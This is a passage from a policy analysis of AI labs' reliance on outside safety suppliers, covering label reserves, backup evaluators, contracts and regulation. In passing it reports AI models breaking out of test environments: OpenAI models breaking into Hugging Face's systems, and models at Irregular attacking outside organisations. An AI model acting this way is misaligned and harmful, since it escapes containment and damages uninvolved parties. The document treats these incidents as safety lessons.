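Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what the lab controls. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction is serious because the Hugging Face attack came from testing well before release. Transluce takes no payment, controls the rest of its report and can publish which requests OpenAI refused. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't keep an unwelcome result entirely to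 themselves.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe the restrictions on its work as essential. This right is useful because a reader who knows that an evaluator couldn't see the monitoring records won't mistake its silence about them for approval.

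Assessors' limited access to employees is another weak point. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An employee who wants to report something embarrassing is unlikely to ask for approval first, so the list probably discourages the reports for which an outside view would be most useful.

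Embedding changes the continuity risks too. Evaluators who use the lab's machines keep less secret material on their own servers for hackers to steal. But if the agreement ends, they lose the tools and the unpublished evidence at once, and a successor can't easily take over their files. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An evaluator can also lose its independence if its ownership changes. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The purchase would have brought a team of specialists into OpenAI but left it with three outside assessors instead of four.

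## How much redundancy safety data work needs

It makes more sense for a lab to start by lining up second suppliers for the work whose loss would do harm soonest than to keep one ready for everything it buys, which would be expensive and would spread its secrets more widely.

### Which work needs a backup first

For each kind of work, a lab has to compare how long the work can stop before somebody gets hurt with how long it takes to qualify a replacement supplier. If the work can stop for six months and qualifying a replacement takes two, the lab can start looking after the supplier has gone. If the work can stop for only one week and qualifying a replacement takes eight, the lab needs something in place beforehand to cover the other seven weeks.

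A live misuse classifier usually needs a backup most urgently. If a company rents the classifier and the seller switches it off, harmful requests can get through within minutes, so the company needs a fallback already installed and tested, such as a downloaded guard model. A lab that hosts its own classifier has more time if updates stop. The detector that Piet and colleagues left without updates still caught about 94% of jailbreaks after nine months, though a new kind of jailbreak could shorten the time a lab has from months to days. Outside reviewers who read flagged conversations also need to be replaced quickly, because a warning that someone is planning an attack is useless if it arrives eight weeks late.

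The urgency of a pre-release test for dangerous capabilities depends on what the lab does when it can't run the test. If it holds the model back, the public can't misuse it, so losing the evaluator mostly delays the release. If the lab releases the model anyway, the harm could start the same day. Finding a replacement is also slow, because few firms can do this work. And delaying the release doesn't remove all the danger, because a model can do damage during development, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

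Routine preference data can be the last priority for redundancy. If a contractor stops supplying it, the lab can reuse old comparisons, generate some with a model, or delay the next training round, and many other firms sell this work. It becomes a higher priority when the lab needs new comparisons to correct dangerous behavior in a model already in use.

Spending is a poor guide to how much redundancy safety data work needs. OpenAI's contracts with Sama for toxic-text labels were worth about a thousandth of what Google planned to spend with Scale AI in 2025. A purchasing department that ranked suppliers by spending would have put Sama near the bottom.

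### Two suppliers with a shared weakness

Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year. The 5% is illustrative, since there seem to be no public data on how often labelling firms are unavailable. If the suppliers fail independently, both are unavailable at once 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or less than a day a year.

Engineers allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. Applied to suppliers, β (beta) is the share of each supplier's failures that come from a cause disabling both. If p is the chance that one supplier is unavailable, then

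P(both unavailable) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared failures, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If a fifth of failures are shared, βp is 1%. Each supplier is then unavailable for its own reasons 4% of the time, and these separate outages coincide 0.16% of the time. In total, both suppliers are unavailable at once 1.16% of the time, more than four times the figure for independent suppliers.

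| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two suppliers unavailable | All of three suppliers unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 30% | 1.62% | 1.50% |

At β = 20%, adding a third supplier barely reduces the risk, while halving β cuts it by about two-fifths. A lab with two suppliers should therefore usually put any extra money into making them more different. The model slightly understates the benefit of a third supplier because, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, it assumes that a common cause disables everything. A third firm with a different owner and different software might well survive.

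An average of 1.16% also makes the interruptions seem milder than they would be. If a shared failure stops both suppliers for eight weeks, 1% unavailability means one such failure about every 15 years. A lab that buys five kinds of safety work, each from its own pair of suppliers, would have one about every three years.

The 20% figure is a guess, because nobody has measured β for labelling firms. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives a β of 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves, and an older checklist by Humphreys goes up to 30%. Two labelling firms could easily be at the high end because they hire from the same labour market and follow the same lab's instructions, whereas engineers can put two sensors in separate rooms and buy them from different makers.

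### What suppliers have in common

Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several things to that cause. When hackers put malicious code in the LiteLLM library, the stolen login was the root cause and the companies' shared use of the library was the coupling factor. A lab can't protect every software project's passwords, but it can look for suppliers with less in common.

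The effect of shared workers on redundancy is harder to judge. If one marketplace closes, the overlap helps because the half of its specialists who also work through the other already know the lab's policy. The overlap doesn't help if those specialists all leave for a better-paid project or all use the same chatbot. Neither marketplace will want to show the lab its list of workers, but an outside auditor could compare the lists and report only how many names match.

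Two suppliers with offices in different countries may both send their overflow to the same small subcontractor, and the lab will find out only if it asks. A shared cloud host matters much less for labelling than for a rented classifier. Cloud outages usually last hours, and a labelling team can catch up the next day, but a classifier has to run continuously.

An acquisition can turn two suppliers into one, as happened when Mercor bought Deeptune. Backup suppliers can also fall short when several customers need them at once. When several labs left Scale at the same time, they called the same rivals. If a standby supplier has promised the same 50 spare labellers to four labs, it can keep its promise to only one of them if all four need the labellers at once.

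The suppliers also have the lab itself in common. If its policy is ambiguous about, say, fertiliser chemistry, both teams may misread it the same way and will then agree perfectly on an overlap set. A third supplier would agree as well. Only someone who knows what the policy was supposed to achieve can find this mistake.

Different tests and labs can also rely on the same outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in tests built by one partner, Irregular. METR now works inside Anthropic and is one of the four assessors that OpenAI named in November, so an accident at METR could disrupt outside assessment at two leading labs.

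Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British government institutes with materially improving the security of the company's systems. Government testers are also useful because they fail for different reasons than startups do. A startup can run out of money or get bought, while a government institute is more likely to lose its budget or fall out with a lab, so the two probably won't fail in the same month.

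### How many labels to keep in reserve

Suppose a lab uses 20,000 new labels a week, and replacing its main supplier takes eight weeks. It also has a warm standby, a second supplier that stays trained by doing a little of the work, which can cover a quarter of the demand. These figures are illustrative too. The lab needs

(20,000 − 5,000) × 8 = 120,000

labels in stock, or it has to cut demand. With 40,000 in stock it could use 10,000 a week, half the normal number. With no stock at all it would have to manage on the standby's 5,000. That might be enough if a model labelled the easiest three-quarters of the messages, although the standby's workers would then get all the hard ones and work more slowly.

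The answer depends heavily on the requalification time, which a lab that has never replaced a supplier will probably underestimate. If requalification takes 12 weeks instead of eight, the lab needs 180,000 labels. It needs far fewer if the standby can increase its output. A standby that delivers 5,000 labels in the first week and adds 2,500 each week after that reaches 20,000 in the seventh week, and the total shortfall is 52,500.

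A stock of 120,000 labels wouldn't cost much, though keeping the labels useful is more difficult. At two minutes a label and $15 an hour, the wages come to $60,000, plus the supplier's margin.

Millions of old labels don't give a lab a reserve, even though labels can be reused, because its classifier has already learned from them. The lab buys new labels because people keep sending new kinds of message, and it can learn about those only from recent traffic. If it holds back 120,000 labels and always uses the oldest first, its classifier is always six weeks behind. If it trains on the newest labels and leaves the reserve alone, the reserve gets more out of date every month.

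A reasonable compromise is to label some extra messages and replace a sixth of the reserve each month, so that nothing in it is more than six months old. That costs about $10,000 a month in wages at the same rates.

Policy changes make some stored labels wrong too. If the lab's revisions change the right answer for 2% of the reserve each month, more than a fifth of it will be wrong after a year. Stored comparisons of model answers also become less useful as models improve, because a reward model trained on an older model's clumsy answers may not be good at choosing between two polished ones.

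A reserve of examples cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the lab can keep trained labellers available to respond to them. Ten labellers, at two minutes a message, could label 2,400 examples in an eight-hour day, and a model could then write variations on those examples. For a live classifier, a small team on call is therefore more useful than a larger reserve.

### What each backup covers

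| Measure | What it covers | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two active suppliers | Either one closing or leaving | Training and checking two teams | Causes they share, including an unclear policy |
| Warm standby | Part of the gap after the main supplier goes | A higher price per label; the lab's time | A long outage, or a rush by other customers for the same staff |
| Retained in-house team | New attacks, hard rulings, training a replacement | Salaries in quiet weeks | Large volumes and rare languages |
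| Guidelines and rulings held by the lab | Loss of what the supplier's staff had learned | Somebody has to write every ruling down | Skills that nobody wrote down |
| Reserve test sets | A leaked or memorised test | Experts' time on questions that may never be needed | Loss of the people who run the tests |
| Independent checks of test environments | Open connections, impossible tasks | Some delay before every test | A supplier closing, or a software flaw nobody knows about |
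| Rehearsed loss of a supplier | Wrong assumptions about the other backups | Lower output during the rehearsal | Slow problems such as careless labels |

Two active suppliers give the best protection against a sudden exit. If each does half the work and one leaves, the other has to double its output, while a standby that does a quarter of the work would have to quadruple its output. The lab can also compare the two suppliers' labels all year, rather than finding out only after one leaves that the other labels differently.

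A warm standby is cheaper, and costs little for work on this scale. Delivering 5,000 labels a week takes four or five people. Training five people for 160 hours at $25 an hour costs $20,000. If the standby charges 20% more than the main supplier's 50 cents a label, the premium adds $26,000 a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a far more expensive precaution, at least for a company that spends billions on computing. If labs don't keep standbys, the reason is more likely to be the effort of managing another firm or the fear of leaks than the price of labels.

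A standby supplier also has to do some of the difficult work. If it gets only the work the main supplier has no time for, which will often be simple, its workers will score well but be unprepared to take over the difficult work in an emergency.

The file of past rulings may be the best value in the table because it shortens the requalification time for every other option. It should record the message, the decision and the reason for each ruling, and the lab should keep it on its own servers. The lab can test the file by giving it to people who have never worked on the project and checking how they label fifty hard cases after a week.

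Before locking away a reserve test set, the lab should run it on an older model to learn how difficult it is compared with the current test. It should also let the people who will run the reserve test practise on a few of the questions, and then discard those questions.

Independent checks address the weakness that Irregular exposed. Anthropic admitted in August that in its cyber tests it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now requires partners to verify the setup before every evaluation, which is a big improvement, but the check isn't independent if the person who built the network also does it.

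Suppose 1 test environment in 500 has an open connection by mistake, and a checker overlooks 1 open connection in 20. If the two errors are unrelated, only 1 environment in 10,000 goes into use with the fault. But suppose half of the open connections come from a misunderstanding that the builder and the checker share, so the checker misses all of those. About 1 environment in 950 then goes into use with the fault, which means the check cuts the risk by slightly less than half. Anthropic blamed this kind of misunderstanding for its incidents at Irregular, so the checker should be somebody who hasn't read the lab's or the evaluator's description of the network.

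To find out whether its backup arrangements work, the lab has to rehearse them by sending no work to its main supplier for a week. It should warn the supplier and still pay it, because labellers who lose a week's pay may not come back. In this example, that costs $7,500 in wages. The lab shouldn't warn its own staff, who may discover that the standby's logins have expired or that the only person who can approve its invoices is on holiday. A week won't show how tired the standby's workers get by week six, so the lab shouldn't conclude too much from a good result.

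### Should the release wait?

Sometimes the backups will fail too, and the lab will have to decide whether to release a model without a required test, or whether to keep running a service with an outdated classifier.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an internal safeguard that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. If the safeguard itself goes down, the output also stops, which engineers call failing closed. The equivalent for an evaluation would be to block a model's release until the result is available.

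The published rules for releases leave more room for judgement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

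When a safety rule applies only once a model reaches a capability threshold, someone has to test whether the model has reached it. A lab that loses its biology evaluator could launch a dangerous model with no recorded violation of the rule. The obvious fix is to assume an untested model has the capability and apply the matching safeguards until someone shows that it doesn't need them.

OpenAI now requires models and their safeguards to pass a safety review before each new stage of use, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A missing evaluation is much harder to overlook when someone has to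 write an argument that depends on it.

In August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's as long as its own safeguards held. That's reasonable if the company can tell whether they are holding, but it relies partly on outside tests to find out. The open connections at Irregular had gone unnoticed for months, though Anthropic did pause its external cyber tests after it discovered the open connections.

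A lab that has a stopping rule also needs redundancy, because without a backup it will be under strong pressure to make an exception. As an invented example, suppose a delay costs a lab $20 million a week, and there's a 1% chance that the missing test would find a serious flaw the lab could fix. An eight-week wait costs $160 million, so it's worthwhile only if the flaw would do more than $16 billion of damage. If a standby evaluator can do the test within a week, the wait costs $20 million and that threshold falls to $2 billion.

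The lab also shouldn't make this calculation by itself. It bears the losses from delay while other people suffer most of the damage, so it will release too early if it decides alone.

Waiting can also be bad for safety, because the new model may be safer than the one people are using now. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5.1 was much less willing than Mythos 5 to take a severely harmful action, so a long delay would have kept the worse model in use. But a lab usually needs tests to know that its new model is safer, so the argument against waiting is strongest when only one of many tests is missing.

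Recent pauses suggest that labs can tolerate a wait of a few weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. During a security drive that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Both companies kept releasing models afterwards. Neither pause came from losing a supplier, though, and the labs could decide when to end them, whereas a lab whose only biology evaluator has closed doesn't know how long it will have to wait.

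If a dangerous-capability test is missing, the best default is to delay the general release. The lab could still give the model to a few trusted partners, as both companies already do with some models, if it assumes the worst about what the model can do. If a classifier refresh is missed, the service is already running, and shutting it down would hurt many people who have done nothing wrong. The lab can instead lower the classifier's threshold, accept more false alarms and set a date by which it will switch off the riskiest features if it still can't update. A shortage of routine preference data should delay only the training that needs it.

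Somebody should write these rules down before a supplier fails, and the person who can waive them shouldn't be responsible for meeting a launch date.

### The case against more suppliers

Every extra supplier is another place from which secrets can leak. If each supplier has a 10% chance of leaking a lab's guidelines in a given year, and two suppliers hold them, the chance that at least one will leak them is 19%. With the earlier figures, the second supplier cuts the time without any labels from 5% to 1.16%, but nearly doubles the risk of a leak. A warm standby is no safer than a full supplier, because it also needs the guidelines to be ready to take over.

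This is a good trade for ordinary preference data, since the instructions aren't very secret and a leak would mainly help competitors. It's a bad trade for rulings on borderline questions about nerve agents. A leak there could help people attack the classifier for as long as the rulings stay in force, whereas a few weeks without fresh labels would probably do little damage. That work should stay with a small in-house team, and the redundancy should come from at least three people who can do it and a model that can do the routine part.

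Much of the work is somewhere in between, and for this work a lab can keep a partly informed standby. It could train the standby on the labelling software, the general policy and some retired examples, but withhold the current rulings until it needs the standby to take over. Suppose this cuts the requalification time from eight weeks to three. If the standby produced nothing useful during those three weeks, the lab would need 60,000 labels in stock, half as many as with a warm standby that covers a quarter of the work for eight weeks. The standby would also have much less information worth stealing. This only works if the training saves five weeks, which the lab could also test in a rehearsal.

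Having contractors work on the lab's own machines also weakens the objection to using two suppliers, since neither then needs to store the rules. But both suppliers depend on the lab's systems, and if the lab has to shut those down after an intrusion, both must stop work. The lab should therefore keep a clean copy of the labelling tools and rulings on a separate system.

Hiring a second evaluation firm adds the risk that it will leak a test or an unreleased model's output, but it can also improve security, since the second firm might notice that the first firm's network is unsecured. A lab can usually ask both firms the same question without showing either one the other's test. For example, each firm can write its own test of whether a model can attack a power grid.

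### What labs have published about their own backups

The labs often write about redundancy between safeguards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy," and its *Managing frontier AI risk* applies the idea to research, internal use and public release. These layers help when a supplier fails, because an outdated classifier is less dangerous if the lab also monitors accounts and trains the model to refuse. They help less if all three safeguards were built with the same supplier's labels.

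Anthropic has named three evaluators it works with, and OpenAI has named four, so neither company depends on a single outside body for everything. This doesn't show which evaluators could take over another's tests, or how long that would take.

Neither company appears to have published how many suppliers it keeps for safety labelling, how long it would take to replace one, whether it has ever rehearsed losing one, or how much labelled data it holds in reserve. Even Anthropic's unusually frank account of its paused tests and flawed training environments contains nothing about backup suppliers.

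Labs have a decent reason to keep some of this private, since a published list of backup suppliers would be useful to hackers. But a lab could leave out the suppliers' names and still publish its longest requalification time and the date of its last rehearsal.

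## Contracts, standards and laws on supplier failure

Almost nothing in AI law requires labs to plan for losing a supplier, so they rely mostly on their contracts for protection. Labs keep these contracts private, so outsiders can't tell how good the protection is. The usual terms come from commercial outsourcing, and some would have worked badly in the cases of 2025 and 2026.

### Terms that matter when a supplier goes

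A notice period sets how long each side must continue the contract after deciding to end it. If a supplier gives 30 days' notice and requalification takes eight weeks, the lab has nearly four weeks without a qualified supplier, even if it starts looking on the first day. Notice from the lab also helps to keep the supplier in business. In the earlier example, the $40 million customer that the firm lost had contributed $14 million a year towards overheads after wages, so 90 days' notice would have been worth about $3.5 million to the firm.

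A handover clause obliges the outgoing supplier to help its replacement, for example by having team leaders explain past rulings. The contract should fix the price of this help in advance, since a departing supplier has little reason to be generous. It should also lift any ban on the lab hiring the supplier's staff if the supplier closes. Staffing firms use such bans to prevent poaching, but after the firm closes they only keep trained people away from the work. A lab could also set aside a bonus for labellers who stay until the handover ends. A bonus of $2,000 each would cost $80,000 for a team of 40, compared with the $300,000 that a delay cost the lab in the earlier hold-up example.

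The lab should own the labels, guidelines and rulings as soon as they exist. The contract should say that the supplier "hereby assigns" its rights, which transfers them at once, because "agrees to assign" gives the lab only a promise. Receiving a copy of the data every week is much safer than relying on the supplier's duty to hand everything over when the contract ends.

Audit rights let the lab inspect a supplier's security and records, but they help only if the lab uses them. Somebody can misconfigure a network a month after even a thorough annual audit, so a contract with an evaluator should also let the lab run a check before each test.

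Incident clauses normally require the supplier to tell the customer about a breach within a fixed time, such as 24 or 72 hours. In Irregular's case the customer, Anthropic, told the supplier, and took three days to do so, so the clause should bind both sides. The confidentiality clause also needs an exception that lets an evaluator warn its other customers and anyone its tests have harmed. Without one, the evaluator may be unable to keep both its promise of confidentiality to one customer and its promise to notify others.

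A change-of-control clause lets the customer leave if the supplier gets a new owner. Many versions apply only when a buyer gets more than half of the voting shares. Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, so such a clause wouldn't have helped Scale's customers. A lab would do better to list the events that worry it, such as any investment by a competing developer or a named manager leaving to join one. It might also ask for a milder right, such as having its project team walled off from the new investor.

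Clauses that limit subcontracting usually require the lab's approval for each subcontractor and bind the subcontractor to the main contract's duties. They also give the lab a list of subcontractors, which it can check for overlap with its backup supplier's list.

### When the supplier is insolvent

Many of these terms are promises by a company that may no longer have the money or staff to keep them. In an American bankruptcy, the trustee who runs the failed company's affairs can reject a contract that neither side has finished performing. The lab can claim damages, but it normally has to share what's left with the other unsecured creditors. If they get ten cents on the dollar, a lab that lost $300,000 would get $30,000, probably long after it needed the labels.

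When a supplier goes bankrupt, waiting for a decision on its contract may harm a lab more than losing the contract would. In a US liquidation, the trustee generally has 60 days to decide whether to keep it. During that time the lab usually can't cancel just because the supplier is bankrupt, since American law overrides most clauses that would allow it. The lab also needs the court's permission to retrieve files from the supplier's servers, even files it owns. English law leaves customers freer to cancel. A company can also wind itself up without going to court, in which case these restrictions may not apply, but there may be nobody left for the lab to contact.

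Contract terms hold up best in a supplier's bankruptcy when they require nothing further from the supplier. If the lab already has the files on its machines and owns them, the trustee has little to withhold. Paying after delivery also helps, because a lab that paid in advance for undelivered labels has to claim the money back alongside other creditors. Ownership also matters for secrecy, because a trustee has to raise money for creditors and might sell a rival the supplier's own record of how it settled the lab's hard cases. Sama's customers now depend on whether their existing contracts cover these points.

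### What AI rules require

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, comes closest to a general duty. Its GOVERN 6 heading covers risks from third-party software, data and other supply-chain issues. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), item 6.2 is met when "contingency processes are in place to handle failures or incidents" involving outside data or AI systems that the organisation considers high-risk. Labels and feedback data fit that description well, but an evaluation firm fits less well because it sells findings rather than data or AI systems.

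NIST's AI Risk Management Framework doesn't prescribe what the contingency process should contain. Its companion profile for generative AI has more practical suggestions. Those reproduced by myctrl.tools include an inventory of every third party with access to the organisation's content and contract clauses that let the organisation evaluate its suppliers. The profile also suggests testing fallbacks, which may mean doing the work by hand. A lab that followed these suggestions would be fairly well prepared, but both documents are voluntary.

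Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that could pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make biological weapons. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also skip the test if it searches early, such as through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fails to find a qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

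This second exception sets out what a developer should do without an evaluator, which the other AI rules do not. But it covers the search for an evaluator, and doesn't require the developer to have a substitute ready in case its evaluator drops out late. A four-week call gives a developer enough time to learn that nobody suitable is available, but not enough to train somebody. The code also has no equivalent rule for the loss of a labelling firm.

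California's SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". The developers' transparency reports must also cover third-party evaluations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The statute requires them to report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a developer whose evaluator closed could apparently comply by reporting that the involvement was small. Readers would learn that a test was missing but might not learn why.

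| Rule | Plan for losing a supplier? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, GOVERN 6 | Yes, in general terms | Voluntary; NIST is revising it |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Only a rule for when no evaluator can be found | Voluntary way to meet binding duties, which the AI Act lets the Commission enforce from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No | In force since January 2026 |
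| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditors | No | Signed in September 2026; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |

The EU code applies mainly to the companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

### What a bank has to write down

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It also covers their technology suppliers, such as cloud hosts and software companies.

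Article 28 requires a bank to keep a register of all its technology service contracts and to mark those that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank, its services or its legal compliance. Before signing a contract, the bank must assess the risks, investigate the supplier and check for conflicts of interest.

Article 29 also requires the bank to check for concentration by considering whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable" and whether the bank already relies on the same firm, or on closely connected ones, for other critical services. The bank must also consider long chains of subcontractors and the insolvency law that would apply if the supplier went bankrupt, including any obstacle to recovering the bank's data urgently.

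The bank needs an exit plan for critical services. Article 28 requires these plans to be "comprehensive, documented" and "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". They must cover both a supplier's failure and a decline in the quality of its work. The bank must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and data to another supplier or in-house. Article 30 requires matching terms in the contract, such as the return of data if the supplier becomes insolvent and, for critical services, a transition period.

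British regulators tell banks to prepare separately for a planned exit from a supplier contract and for a "stressed exit" after the supplier fails or becomes insolvent. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated supplier must report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected banks, and prepare for the end of its services.

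A European bank that uses Claude for a critical function would need a tested plan for losing Anthropic as a supplier, but Anthropic doesn't need one for losing the firms that help make Claude safe. Mitratech's *The NIST AI RMF and Third-Party Risk* describes US guidance for financial institutions, a Treasury framework from February 2026 with 230 control objectives for their use of AI and a section on third parties.

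Some of the banks' duties would suit AI labs better than others:

| Bank's duty | For safety labelling | For evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Register of suppliers | Easy to copy | Easy to copy, and would show which labs share a firm |
| Concentration check | Useful if it includes shared workers | Will mostly confirm that there are few alternatives |
| Tested exit plan | Useful, with an overlap set added | Must also settle whether a release waits |
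| Return of data | Brings back labels but not skills | The evaluator needs to keep evidence for its findings |
| Right to audit | Useful | Probably the most valuable duty of all |
| Easy termination | Useful | Could help a lab punish bad news |

The register is probably the best place to start. Any competent lab already knows whom it pays, so compiling the register should take little work. A regulator that collected the registers could see which suppliers several labs depend on, which outsiders can't see now. European supervisors used the banks' registers this way, and in November 2025 they designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector.

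An exit plan needs more adapting for a lab. A bank's sums come out the same when it moves its records to a new cloud host, but labels change when a lab moves its labelling to a new team, so the lab's plan has to include a way to measure the change. A lab would also need a different definition of "critical", based on harm to the public. Losing the Sama contracts was never going to threaten OpenAI's finances, but a worse toxic-text filter could have hurt people outside the company.

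Termination rights are the hardest provisions to apply to AI evaluators. DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance, assumes that the customer should control the supplier, and requires banks to be able to leave a supplier with serious weaknesses. But an evaluator's job includes reporting findings the lab doesn't want to hear, and a lab with the same right could use it to drop the evaluator over them. A sensible compromise would let the lab suspend a test immediately for security reasons, but require it to explain any permanent termination to a regulator and allow the evaluator to publish its own account.

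Labs might also write excellent plans and never test them. DORA's testing requirement is the part most worth copying, and a regulator would have to ask for the test results as well as the plan.

### Victims with no right to be told

Contracts and exit plans protect the customer, but models on Irregular's test systems attacked organisations that weren't customers of anyone involved. The Next Web describes Irregular as having "no disclosure obligations to anyone it damaged", which seems broadly right as far as AI law goes.

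Privacy law doesn't fill the gap well. The EU's data protection rules, for example, put the main duty to report a breach on the organisation that controls the personal data. If a model under test steals a company's customer records, that duty falls on the company, which may not know about the theft. The victims might be able to sue, but only once they find out. When Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, or whether the police had been in touch, none answered.

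Public pressure doesn't ensure disclosure either. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who argues that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties than those confined to their own systems. That is probably true in general, but Google judged that its incidents didn't require public disclosure even though they involved third parties.

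California's SB 53 wouldn't have changed this. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and there's no report that Irregular's tests injured anyone.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would drop that condition and cut the deadline to 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred. If a model attacking a third party during a test counts as "loss of control", Anthropic would have had to report by 27 July, three days before its public disclosure, and Google by early August, about six weeks before it confirmed its incidents. But these reports would go confidentially to the Commerce Department, so they would do little to help a company that doesn't know it has an intruder.

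A better rule would require whoever runs a test, whether a lab or an evaluator, to contact a victim privately within a few days of identifying it. The main objection is that early reports are often wrong, but the tester can correct a private warning later, and the victim can start changing its passwords in the meantime. Publication could wait until the victim has fixed the weakness. METR publicly described two security incidents of its own, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, so even a small evaluator can manage disclosure.

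### Should evaluators need a licence?

Irregular told Martin in August that it was preparing a white paper on how to contain models during cyber tests. By the end of that month, Anthropic had its own list of requirements for partners. Neither binds the rest of the industry. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that companies run consequential tests of frontier systems without legally enforceable security and containment standards.

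Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from "covered" audits after that. SB 813 creates a higher grade, the independent verification organisation, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and gives the state until January 2028 to write the criteria. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it decides whether to suspend a designation.

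These laws probably wouldn't have covered Irregular, because they define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a model can break into a network is testing the model, not those controls. SB 813 also makes hiring a verification organisation voluntary. California could therefore end up disciplining careful compliance auditors over password security while the riskiest tests happen outside the scope of these laws.

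Federal proposals go further. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that would have had the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organisation, which would report on them at least every six months. Any specialist that the organisation hired for part of the work would "stand in the place of" it and owe the same duties. A firm like Irregular would therefore have those duties if an auditor hired it, but apparently not if a lab hired it directly.

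Licensing also creates a new way to lose a supplier. The bill would require the government to revoke an organisation's licence in several situations, including when models it had verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the organisation had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Revoking a bad evaluator's licence is reasonable, but all its customers would lose their evaluator on the same day and have at most six months to find another before a report was due. A regulator should identify possible replacements before it revokes a licence.

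Opposition to California's laws came mostly from business. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that the state was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. OpenAI supported both laws.

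The Chamber's point about quality is reasonable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) favours outside assessment in principle, but describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants. Security is much easier to check. Testing whether a machine used for evaluations can reach the internet doesn't require a mature science of AI evaluation, so a containment standard could be set before the harder questions about quality are settled.

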